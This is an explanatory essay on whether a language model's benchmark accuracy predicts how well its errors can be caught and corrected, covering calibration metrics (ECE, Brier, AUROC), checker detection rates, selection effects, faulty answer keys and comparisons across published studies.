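# Does benchmark accuracy predict how reliably a language model's errors can be caught and corrected?

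## What does an accuracy score leave out?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next word fragment is. Researchers compare these models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark usually produces an accuracy score, the share of questions the model answers correctly. People who rely on the answers also need to know whether the model shows doubt about its wrong answers, whether someone checking the work would notice the mistakes, and whether anyone could then correct them.

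An accuracy score doesn't show how easily a user can find a model's errors. Suppose two hypothetical models, X and Y, each answer eight of ten test questions correctly, so both have an accuracy of 80%. Beside every answer, each model also prints its confidence, an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. X prints 90% beside its eight correct answers and 20% beside its two errors, so a user needs to recheck only the two doubtful answers. Y prints 95% beside all ten, so a user has to recheck everything or accept two errors without knowing where they are.

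In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of success rates for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They argue that a success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails predictably on certain tasks or at random.

### Two things confidence can get right

The confidence number can come from several sources. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities the model computes for its own words, a figure it states on request ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. Another common method is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question many times and the share of matching answers is taken as the confidence. These signals can disagree about the same answer, so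 calling a model "unsure" means little without specifying which signal was used.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

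$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here N is the number of answers and n_b the number in bin b. Zero is perfect. For X, the eight answers at 90% are all correct (a gap of 0.10) and the two at 20% are all wrong (a gap of 0.20), so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12. Y has a single bin, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.80, and an ECE of 0.15. The two models differ enormously in usefulness and hardly at all in ECE. (Y could also lower its ECE without any change in how it reports doubt, simply by getting more questions right.)

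Discrimination is the property that ECE misses here: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its measure has an unwieldy name, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The meaning is simpler. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence; AUROC, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it, is how often the bet wins. With the usual convention that a tie counts as half a win, the formula is

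$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_{\text{right}} \times n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Pairing each of the eight right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives 16 pairs. X ranks all 16 correctly and scores 1. Y ties on all 16 and scores 0.5, the score expected by chance. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) interprets the measure the same way in medical diagnosis, as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease is rated more likely to have it than a randomly chosen patient without it.

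A third measure reflects both properties at once. The Brier score takes its name from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, whose problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) was how to grade a forecast that came as a probability. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

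$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

X scores 0.016 and Y scores 0.1825, where lower is better. Y's confidence is 15 percentage points too high, which accounts for 0.15² = 0.0225 of its score. The other 0.16 arises because Y reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers, and changing that shared value would not remove it.

A model can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. If Y reported 80% confidence on every answer instead of 95%, its confidence would match its accuracy but would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If X reported 55% on its right answers and 45% on its wrong ones, its confidence would separate the two perfectly but would be poorly calibrated. Both models would still be 80% accurate.

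| Model | Confidence on the 8 right answers | Confidence on the 2 wrong answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 0.12 | 0.016 | 1.0 |
| Y | 95% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.5 |
| Y, lowered | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| X, squeezed | 55% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 1.0 |

The lowered Y is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for finding errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the same example with a constant confidence of 70%. The squeezed X has the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, yet a user who rechecks every answer with confidence below 50% will find both mistakes. A user who multiplies the confidence by a sum of money needs calibration, but discrimination is enough for deciding which answers to recheck.

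ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bins, even when the model stays the same. With ten equal bins, the squeezed X has an ECE of 0.45 because its confidence scores of 45% and 55% fall in different bins. With five equal bins, they fall in the same bin, where the average confidence is 53% and the accuracy is 80%, so the ECE drops to 0.27.

### What a checker adds

So far, the only sign of a possible error has come from the model that gave the answer, but in many systems a separate step checks the answer before anyone uses it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the model that produces the answer the generator and the model that judges it the verifier. The verifier sees the problem and the proposed solution, but not the answer key, and accepts or rejects the solution.

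Two rates describe how well a checker separates right answers from wrong ones. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects, and the acceptance rate is the share of right answers that it accepts. In the verification literature, these are the "true negative rate" and the "true positive rate". A wrong answer that the checker accepts is an uncaught error.

Both rates are necessary because a checker can agree with the answer key most of the time and still be useless. A checker that accepts everything is 80% accurate on the ten answers of X or Y, because eight of them are correct. Its acceptance rate is 100% and its detection rate is zero. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that is right 90% of the time. The same checker would be 90% accurate on that generator's answers, though it would still detect no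 errors. A checker that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate and is equally useless. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 50% for both checkers.

A checker's overall accuracy doesn't show how it trades missed violations against false alarms. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two automatic judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. One judge agreed with the correct labels 90% of the time and the other 85%. The judge with 90% agreement missed 36 of the 83 violations, while the other missed 20. The first judge scored higher overall because it raised fewer false alarms on the harmless responses, which made up most of the set. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed violation does.

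A confidence number can also serve as a checker. Rejecting every answer below 50% gives X a detection rate and an acceptance rate of 100%. For Y, any cut-off either accepts all ten answers or rejects all ten. AUROC summarises how the two rates trade off across all cut-offs, so it is more informative than ECE about catching errors.

### Noticing, locating, repairing

Catching an error does not fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into three tasks and measures each separately: deciding whether a solution contains an error, finding the first incorrect step, and producing a new solution with the right answer.

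A simple arithmetic problem shows why it is useful to separate noticing, locating and repairing an error. A shop has 12 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 10 pens; how many are left? A model writes that 12 × 6 = 74, and that 74 − 10 = 64. Noticing means judging this solution wrong, locating means pointing to the multiplication, and repairing means arriving at 62. A reader could notice the error without locating it, for instance by seeing that 64 plus 10 is not a multiple of 6. A model could also repair the error without noticing it, if it works the problem afresh and happens to multiply correctly. If a study reports only how many wrong answers became right, its readers can't tell whether the model understood the mistake or just happened to get the right answer on a second attempt.

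In an early experiment, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested how well models find mistakes, then gave them the true location of each mistake and tested repair alone. The models struggled to find mistakes but could correct them once given the location. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, also isolate the stages. They use an "oracle" with access to the answer key to tell the model that a solution is wrong, so the model only has to locate and repair the error. This oracle is useful only in experiments, because someone who already had the answer key would not need the model.

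False alarms matter because a checker with a low acceptance rate sends right answers back to be redone, and some of the new answers are wrong. Samanta and colleagues found that existing self-correction systems can introduce more errors than they fix when they judge their own work.

The meaning of a result depends on whether the checker is the model itself, another model or a person. In intrinsic self-correction, a model repairs its own answer with no outside information. Because the same model solves and checks, a misunderstanding that produced the error may well survive the review. When another model checks, the detection rate depends on both the model that wrote the answer (the generator) and the model that checks it (the verifier). An experimenter therefore has to use the same verifier for two generators to show that one's errors are harder to detect than the other's.

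A person judging an answer, or a model standing in for one, can often read the generator's written explanation. Zhu and colleagues call the degree to which that explanation helps a reader judge whether the answer is right "error verifiability". It differs from the general detectability of errors, since a reader may spot a wrong answer without an explanation but may accept the same answer after reading a fluent one. The last property, correctability, is how often a wrong answer is turned into a right one, whether the model works alone or with help.

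### How one score came to stand for quality

Standard reasoning benchmarks don't measure how reliably a model's errors can be caught and corrected. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems, AIME has competition math problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro has college-level questions from many subjects. A grader usually compares each final answer with the answer key and counts the matches.

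*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) traces the practice of reporting accuracy to the "common task" method, which the American defence research agency DARPA adopted in the late 1980s. Researchers train a system on one part of a dataset and report its accuracy on another. The results are objective, and anyone can reproduce them if the dataset is public. Kearns writes that researchers gradually came to report scores as if they were capabilities, describing a good result on a mathematics benchmark as "mathematical reasoning". *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles, says that a benchmark is only as good as its link to what it is meant to measure.

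There is decent empirical support for trusting a single score, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). Between different kinds of benchmark, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. It warns, however, that the correlations rest on few observations and that a wide range of release dates inflates them, since models built years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The figures also mostly relate one measure of success to another, so they do little to show whether general capability predicts calibration or how easily errors can be detected. Developers' reports seldom help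 answer that question, because recent ones leave calibration out.

Image recognition provided an early sign that accuracy might not predict how reliably a model's errors can be caught and corrected. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated, with confidence well above their actual success rate.

### The question, stated exactly

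Suppose we know only that model A scores higher than model B. Can we infer that A is better calibrated, or that its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones? Would the same checker reject a larger share of A's wrong answers than of B's? Would A's explanations make its wrong answers easier to recognise? Would A correct more of them, alone or with help?

Higher accuracy does not logically imply that a model's errors are easier or harder to catch. If Y got a ninth answer right, it would become the more accurate model, but its confidence still would not indicate which answer was wrong. Any link has to come from how developers build and train real models, and it could plausibly run in either direction. Checking a solution requires much of the same knowledge as producing one, so a stronger model should be a better judge of answers, including its own. But the obvious errors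 may disappear first as a model improves, leaving a smaller set of mistakes that look right. Both could be true at once, in which case a more accurate model might be better at checking other models' work while its own mistakes are harder to check.

The question concerns the share of errors that someone catches or repairs, and that share can fall even when the number of uncaught errors also falls. If model A makes half as many errors as model B, A may leave fewer uncaught even when each one is harder to spot. "Scores higher" is also ambiguous. It can refer to two models on one test, one model on an easier and a harder test, or one model before and after further training, and a pattern in one of these comparisons may not appear in the others.

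## What can distort a comparison between accuracy and error-catching?

### Three meanings of "predict"

Someone choosing between two models needs to know how accuracy relates to error-catching across several models on the same test. Someone deciding which jobs to give a model they already have needs that model's results on several tests. A developer deciding whether to train a model further needs results from its checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive points in training.

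These comparisons can point in opposite directions. In this invented example, one checker reviews the answers of two models on two tests:

| Model | Accuracy, easier test | Detection rate, easier test | Accuracy, harder test | Detection rate, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 95% | 60% | 65% | 30% |

Models A and B each have a higher detection rate on the test where they are more accurate. On both tests, though, B is more accurate than A and has a detection rate 10 points lower. A researcher who put all four results on one chart would find a correlation of 0.82 between accuracy and detection, and might recommend B despite its lower detection rates.

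Comparisons between checkpoints from one training run come closest to showing the effect of training, because the model's design stays fixed. Models from different developers also differ in size, training data, release date and how their developers taught them to express doubt, and any of these differences could produce a correlation between accuracy and error-catching. But a result from checkpoints reflects only one training recipe, and another recipe might produce the opposite result.

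### Accuracy is built into the calibration score

Y, the hypothetical model that states 95% confidence in every answer, would get these scores at three levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.4525 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.0925 | 0.5 |

AUROC stays at chance while calibration improves steadily with accuracy. Calibration can improve in the same way when confidence varies, as long as the model is overconfident in every bin. All the gaps then have the same sign, so the absolute values in the formula make no difference and the sum reduces to

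$$\text{ECE} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

If an overconfident model's average confidence stays the same, each extra point of accuracy lowers its expected calibration error (ECE) by one point. For an underconfident model, higher accuracy raises ECE instead. A model whose confidence is always 70% would have an ECE of 0.20 at 50% accuracy, zero at 70%, and 0.20 again at 90%.

Real agents show much the same pattern. τ-bench is a simulated customer-service test in which an agent talks to a customer and changes records in a database, and a run counts as a success only if the final database matches the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on its airline tasks and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. Princeton's *GPT-5.5*, *GPT-5.2*, *Claude 3.5 Haiku* and *Claude 3 Haiku* pages, part of the study's online dashboard, list calibration as one minus ECE,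 which gives these figures:

| Agent | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.795 | 0.110 | 0.905 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.603 | 0.272 | 0.875 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.423 | 0.471 | 0.894 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.205 | 0.671 | 0.876 |

Accuracy nearly quadruples from the bottom of the table to the top, while the last column barely moves. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in all the agents on this benchmark, so the last column is roughly each agent's average confidence. The weakest and the strongest seem to claim about the same chance of success, near 90%, and the strongest has a lower ECE mainly because it succeeds more often. (AUROC also rises, from 0.411 to 0.720, and this arithmetic can't account for that.)

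On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the full set of airline tasks, accuracy and ECE have a correlation of −0.88 across 13 agents. This is not strong evidence that capable agents can recognize when they are likely to be wrong, because 13 agents that all reported 90% confidence on every task would produce a correlation of −1. With confidence fixed, ECE falls as accuracy rises. The real agents differ in how much confidence they report, since accuracy plus ECE ranges from 0.76 to 0.99, so this effect explains much of the pattern but not all of it.

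Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability metrics as independent of raw accuracy, which is hard to accept for calibration or for their overall predictability score, which is one minus the Brier score. They acknowledge that a model that is always right and always claims certainty is perfectly calibrated, but reply that current agents are far from that point. The table above suggests that accuracy affects these scores well before then. Researchers can guard against this effect by also reporting AUROC, or by comparing each model with a hypothetical one that is equally accurate but states the same confidence for every answer.

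### A stronger model fails on harder problems

Detection rates have a different problem. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors on easy problems and 30% of those on hard problems, no matter which model made them. A weak model and a strong model take the same test:

| Model | Errors on easy problems | Errors on hard problems | Errors caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 20 | 24 + 6 = 30 of 50 | 60% |
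| Strong | 2 | 18 | 1.6 + 5.4 = 7 of 20 | 35% |

The detection rate for the strong model's errors is 25 points lower because the model avoids most of the errors that are easy to catch. On problems of the same kind, its errors are no harder to catch than the weak model's. This is a selection effect, since a model's ability determines which problems it gets wrong.

Whether the effect counts as a distortion depends on the question. A user of the strong model will miss 65% of its errors, but that is 13 missed errors, compared with 20 for the weak model. The 65% figure becomes misleading when someone takes it as evidence that stronger models write more convincing wrong answers.

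To test that claim, an experimenter can keep only the problems that both models got wrong and give both sets of answers to the same checker. Zhou and colleagues use this control in their study of verifiers. Any remaining difference in detection comes from what the models wrote. The experimenter could also sort problems by difficulty and compare the models within each group.

Both remedies have drawbacks. In the example, the two models share at most 20 failures, 18 of them on hard problems. Comparing only shared failures would therefore drop at least 28 of the weak model's 30 easy errors, leaving almost no evidence of how the models differ on easy problems. Sorting by difficulty keeps more of the data but needs a measure of difficulty, which researchers often base on how many models solve each problem. Within a broad group labelled "hard", the strong model's errors can still be on harder problems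 than the weak model's.

The mix of easy and hard problems also affects discrimination, and this matters most when a study compares tests. For example, a model's stated confidence might depend only on whether a question is easy or hard. It states 90% on easy questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 30% on hard ones, where it is right 30% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 on a test of only easy or only hard questions, but 0.81 on a test with 50 of each. A test with a wide range of difficulty can therefore make the same confidence look far more informative than a uniform test would.

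### Accurate models leave few errors to study

A detection rate is a share of errors, so its precision depends on the number of errors and not on the length of the test. For a rate p estimated from n independent errors, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a checker appears to catch 50% of a model's errors in a sample of 30, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the true rate might be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 384 errors. Collecting that many takes fewer than 800 questions if the model is 50% accurate, but almost 7,700 if it is 95% accurate.

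Comparing two models is even harder, because both rates are uncertain. In the selection example, the difference between 60% and 35% has a margin of error of about 25 points, as large as the difference itself. In a real study with 50 errors from one model and 20 from the other, that result would be barely distinguishable from chance.

Running the same questions again adds less information than the number of runs suggests. An agent that succeeds about 80% of the time on 26 tasks, as GPT-5.5 did in the τ-bench results above, fails the equivalent of about five tasks. Five runs of each task would give about 26 failed runs, but many would repeat the same failure, and the formula assumes that failures are independent. Having few distinct failures also makes AUROC less reliable, because every pair it counts includes a wrong answer.

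### Some "errors" belong to the answer key

All of these measures treat the answer key as the truth. If the key is wrong and the model is right, the study counts a correct answer as an error. A confident model then looks overconfident, and a checker that rightly accepts the answer seems to have missed an error.

Faulty answer keys mark some right answers as errors, which distorts the measured catch rate most for the most accurate models. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 20 faulty keys, and two models both answer those 20 correctly. The weak model makes 300 real mistakes and the strong one makes 20. The checker rejects 60% of real mistakes from either model and 10% of right answers. According to the key, the weak model has 320 errors, of which the checker rejects 182, or 57%. The strong model has 40, of which the checker rejects 14, or 35%. The faulty keys alone create this 22-point gap,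 since the checker catches the same share of both models' real mistakes.

It is realistic to assume that two answer keys in a hundred are faulty. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined fifteen sets of benchmark questions. In several, including GSM8K, a larger share of questions was mislabelled or badly written than frontier models reportedly got wrong.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the automatic grader, and 19 to the model. In one grader error, the model received no credit for giving the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

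Only 19 of the 308 reviewed cases were real errors, but the resulting 94% false rate can't be generalized to all the model's recorded errors. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every one of the model's attempts. Wrong answer keys are concentrated among these questions, because a model that consistently answers correctly will be marked wrong every time if the key is wrong. Recorded errors are more likely to be real when the grader rejected only some of the attempts. Still, a researcher who used those 308 cases to study how easily a checker catches this model's errors would mostly be studying correct answers.

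Faulty answer keys also distort the comparison of errors on shared problems, because two good models will both be marked wrong on a question whose key is wrong. In the example with 1,000 questions, the two models share at most 40 recorded errors, and 20 of those come from the faulty keys. This remedy for the selection effect therefore depends on a clean answer key more than the original comparison did.

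τ-bench offers a rare before-and-after comparison for a measure of error-catching. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 remaining tasks adds that some of the discarded ones referred to past dates, which made the requested action impossible. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the clean one, predictability improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most. Their explanation is that an agent that confidently solves a task but disagrees with a wrong key had unfairly counted as overconfident. Consistency between runs and robustness to changes in wording or data format did not reliably improve.

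That explanation is sound, but the arithmetic link between accuracy and calibration also affects these scores. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, which covers the model at a high reasoning setting, lists an accuracy of 51.6% and a predictability score of 0.649 on all 50 tasks. Princeton's matching page for the clean tasks lists 67.7% and 0.776. With those accuracies, an agent that always stated 95% confidence would have raised its predictability score from 0.56 to 0.71, a slightly larger gain. The rise in AUROC from 0.623 to 0.747 is better evidence that the bad tasks had hidden some of the model's ability to tell its successes from its failures, although 26 tasks are too few to rule out luck.

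Checking every answer key by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers look for ways to find the suspicious ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Land also found that new benchmarks inherit wrong labels from the older datasets they draw on, so a result that holds on two related benchmarks may depend on the same wrong labels.

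A simpler approach is to look for questions on which many models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) warns against treating such agreement as proof that the key is wrong, since models may share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. The paper reports a manual check of three suspicious questions from GPQA-Diamond, a part of GPQA. The check found independent evidence of a wrong label in one, ambiguity in another, and a wrong option repeated by the models in the third. Deleting every question that the models jointly dispute would also delete their shared mistakes, which another model is likely to miss when checking answers.

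*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that models score lower on questions with several writing errors, and that removing flawed questions changes the ranking of models more than chance would. Revising a benchmark can also introduce flaws. The paper examined MMLU-Pro, which made an older test harder by adding wrong options written by language models, and found that some of its questions ended up with more than one correct answer. The counts of flawed questions are approximate because language models did the flagging. The best of these models agreed with human annotators on 82% of writing-rule labels, while a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 74%.

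Faulty questions can distort a comparison of detection rates even when they barely affect a comparison of accuracy. When *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* removed 140 disputed questions, the average accuracy gap between the two answering methods it compared grew only from 4.1 to 4.4 points. A wrong answer key usually lowers both scores by the same amount, so much of its effect on the gap cancels out. Detection rates don't have this protection, because the same few wrong keys make up a small share of a weak model's recorded errors and a large share of a strong model's.

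## Are more accurate models better calibrated?

### One model on several tests

The strongest correlations between accuracy and calibration come from testing one model on both easy and hard benchmarks. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini, four reasoning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each model answered questions from five benchmarks and stated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The benchmarks ranged from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the models nearly always answered correctly, to SimpleQA, a much harder set of short factual questions. The correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) was −1 for Gemini, close to −1 for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for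 Claude.

Each correlation uses five points, one per benchmark, all from the same model. Gemini's −1 means that Gemini is worse calibrated on benchmarks where it is less accurate. It doesn't show that a model more accurate than Gemini on a given benchmark would also be better calibrated on it. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so a model whose ECE barely changed could also have a correlation of −1. With only five points, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so Claude's −0.69 could plausibly be chance.

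Mei and colleagues attribute the pattern to overconfidence, since the models typically claimed more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. If confidence stays that high on every benchmark, ECE falls as accuracy rises, by the arithmetic already described. The researchers therefore treat a strong correlation between accuracy and ECE as a fault. A well-calibrated model would lower its confidence on hard benchmarks, which would keep its ECE low on every benchmark and bring the correlation close to zero. Claude had the weakest correlation and the best calibration overall.

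An underconfident model can show the opposite pattern. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. These are the results for one of them, OpenAI's o3, on four of the sets:

| Question set | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 86.1% | 82.6% | 0.04 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school entrance test) | 96.5% | 81.5% | 0.15 |
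| SAT-EN (reading comprehension from a college entrance test) | 97.7% | 75.6% | 0.22 |
| SciQ (science trivia) | 98.1% | 82.7% | 0.15 |

o3 is best calibrated on the set where it is least accurate, and the correlation between its accuracy and its ECE is +0.90. Its confidence stays around 80%, which is about right for BoolQ and far too low for the other three.

Both patterns fit what psychologists call the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. To test for this effect in models, Michael and colleagues built a question set called LifeEval. Each question gives the model an American's sex and current age, and the model estimates the person's age at death. It then gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which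 is compared with the actual probability from official life tables. The models' confidence averaged 34.2% for the one-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the actual probability was 92.0%.

The models that Mei and colleagues tested were mostly overconfident, so easier tests brought their accuracy closer to their confidence, but o3 was already underconfident, so easier tests widened the gap between its accuracy and its confidence.

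### Several models on one test

When different models take the same test, the link between accuracy and calibration is less consistent. The figures that Michael and colleagues publish for their 11 models give a different answer for each question set:

| Question set | Lowest and highest accuracy | Correlation of accuracy with ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 29% and 97% | −0.93 |
| BoolQ | 69% and 86% | −0.58 |
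| SAT-EN | 84% and 99% | −0.08 |
| SciQ | 91% and 98% | +0.09 |

On the logic puzzles, four models scored above 95% and seven scored below 46%. The weaker group was badly overconfident. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had an average stated confidence of 89% but was right 34% of the time. On the two easiest sets, most models were underconfident, and accuracy had almost no relation to ECE. The BoolQ correlation depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, and leaving that model out reduces it to −0.32.

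Even on the logic puzzles, equally accurate models could differ widely. o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored 96.5%, with ECEs of 0.15, 0.01 and 0.04. (After the researchers removed questions that some models had failed to answer properly, only 86 puzzles remained.)

Michael and colleagues also report how closely models' stated confidence followed their actual probability of being right. The correlation averaged 0.94 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. These figures appear to come from LifeEval, the only set for which the actual probability is known. Accuracy can hardly explain the difference, because ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.6% on LifeEval, not far below the best possible score of 56.8%. Average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others, so whether a model was a reasoning model predicted its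 calibration far better than its score did.

Some of the reasoning models may have had an unfair advantage, because LifeEval's answers come from public life tables. An automated judge found strong signs that DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific figures from those tables in more than 70% of their responses, o3 in about half, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only 0.1%. But memorisation doesn't explain the whole gap. Among responses with no evidence of memorised figures, Claude's ECE was 0.037 and that of GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI, was 0.084.

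A broader comparison gives more support to the link. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote themselves and kept private. Some questions required spatial reasoning or precise calculation. Others asked for a specific word from a well-known book, or for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. In the published figures, the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the 15 models is −0.79, or −0.71 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was both the least accurate and by far the worst calibrated.

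ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise instead that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 76.0%, but both had a Brier score of 0.103. Their ECEs were 0.086 and 0.069, a difference small enough to come from variation between runs.

Still, the link is much weaker among the nine most accurate models, where the correlation between accuracy and ECE is only −0.26. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, were both right about 69% of the time, but their ECEs were 0.096 and 0.198. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 70.5% and had an ECE of 0.053, lower than any model's. One person's answers to 200 questions aren't enough to conclude much about people in general, but they show that good calibration is possible with middling accuracy.

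### When a good calibration score is just a high accuracy score

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on 200 proofs with missing steps. Each proof turned one algebraic expression into another by applying given equations. The model had to fill the gap or report that no valid steps could fill it, and a program checked the result. The model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted into probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

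In the study, more accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the correlation was far from perfect. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that is rarely right has a large calibration error unless its confidence is also low. Several of the weakest models completed fewer than 5% of the proofs correctly, and a model that is right 3% of the time but always rates its confidence at 4 (equivalent to 75%) has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.72.

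The same arithmetic can flatter a strong model. The last column below gives the ECE that each of four leading models would have had if it had kept its accuracy and chosen the highest confidence rating every time:

| Model | Accuracy | Actual ECE | ECE if always 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
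| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same expected calibration error (ECE). Gemini 3.1 Pro could have achieved nearly the same ECE by claiming to be almost certain of every proof. Doing so would have given GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 a higher ECE, so their confidence must have reflected their failures much better. Claude Opus 4.5's calibration is therefore more impressive than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, even though Claude Opus 4.5 completed half as many proofs.

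Gemini 3 Pro was the second most accurate model, but its lead over GPT-5.2 is well within the seven-point margin of error, so the two are better seen as equally accurate, even though one has more than twice the ECE of the other. Two less accurate models show a similar contrast. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40% of the proofs, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5, but its ECE was above 0.4.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that good calibration doesn't follow from reasoning ability alone. They suspect that the developers of the three best-calibrated models used an additional training signal that tied confidence to correctness, though they have no direct evidence of this. Their results also depend on how they converted ratings into probabilities. They counted a rating of 4 as 75%, so a model that used it to mean 60% would look overconfident.

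A smaller study reports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In *Double-Calibration*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions that could have several correct answers. They measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and wrong answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had F1 scores between 43.3 and 44.6 and ECEs between 0.24 and 0.28. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best F1, 51.8, and the worst ECE, 0.41. It gave about 80% of its predictions a confidence of 100%, but only around 60% of those were right.

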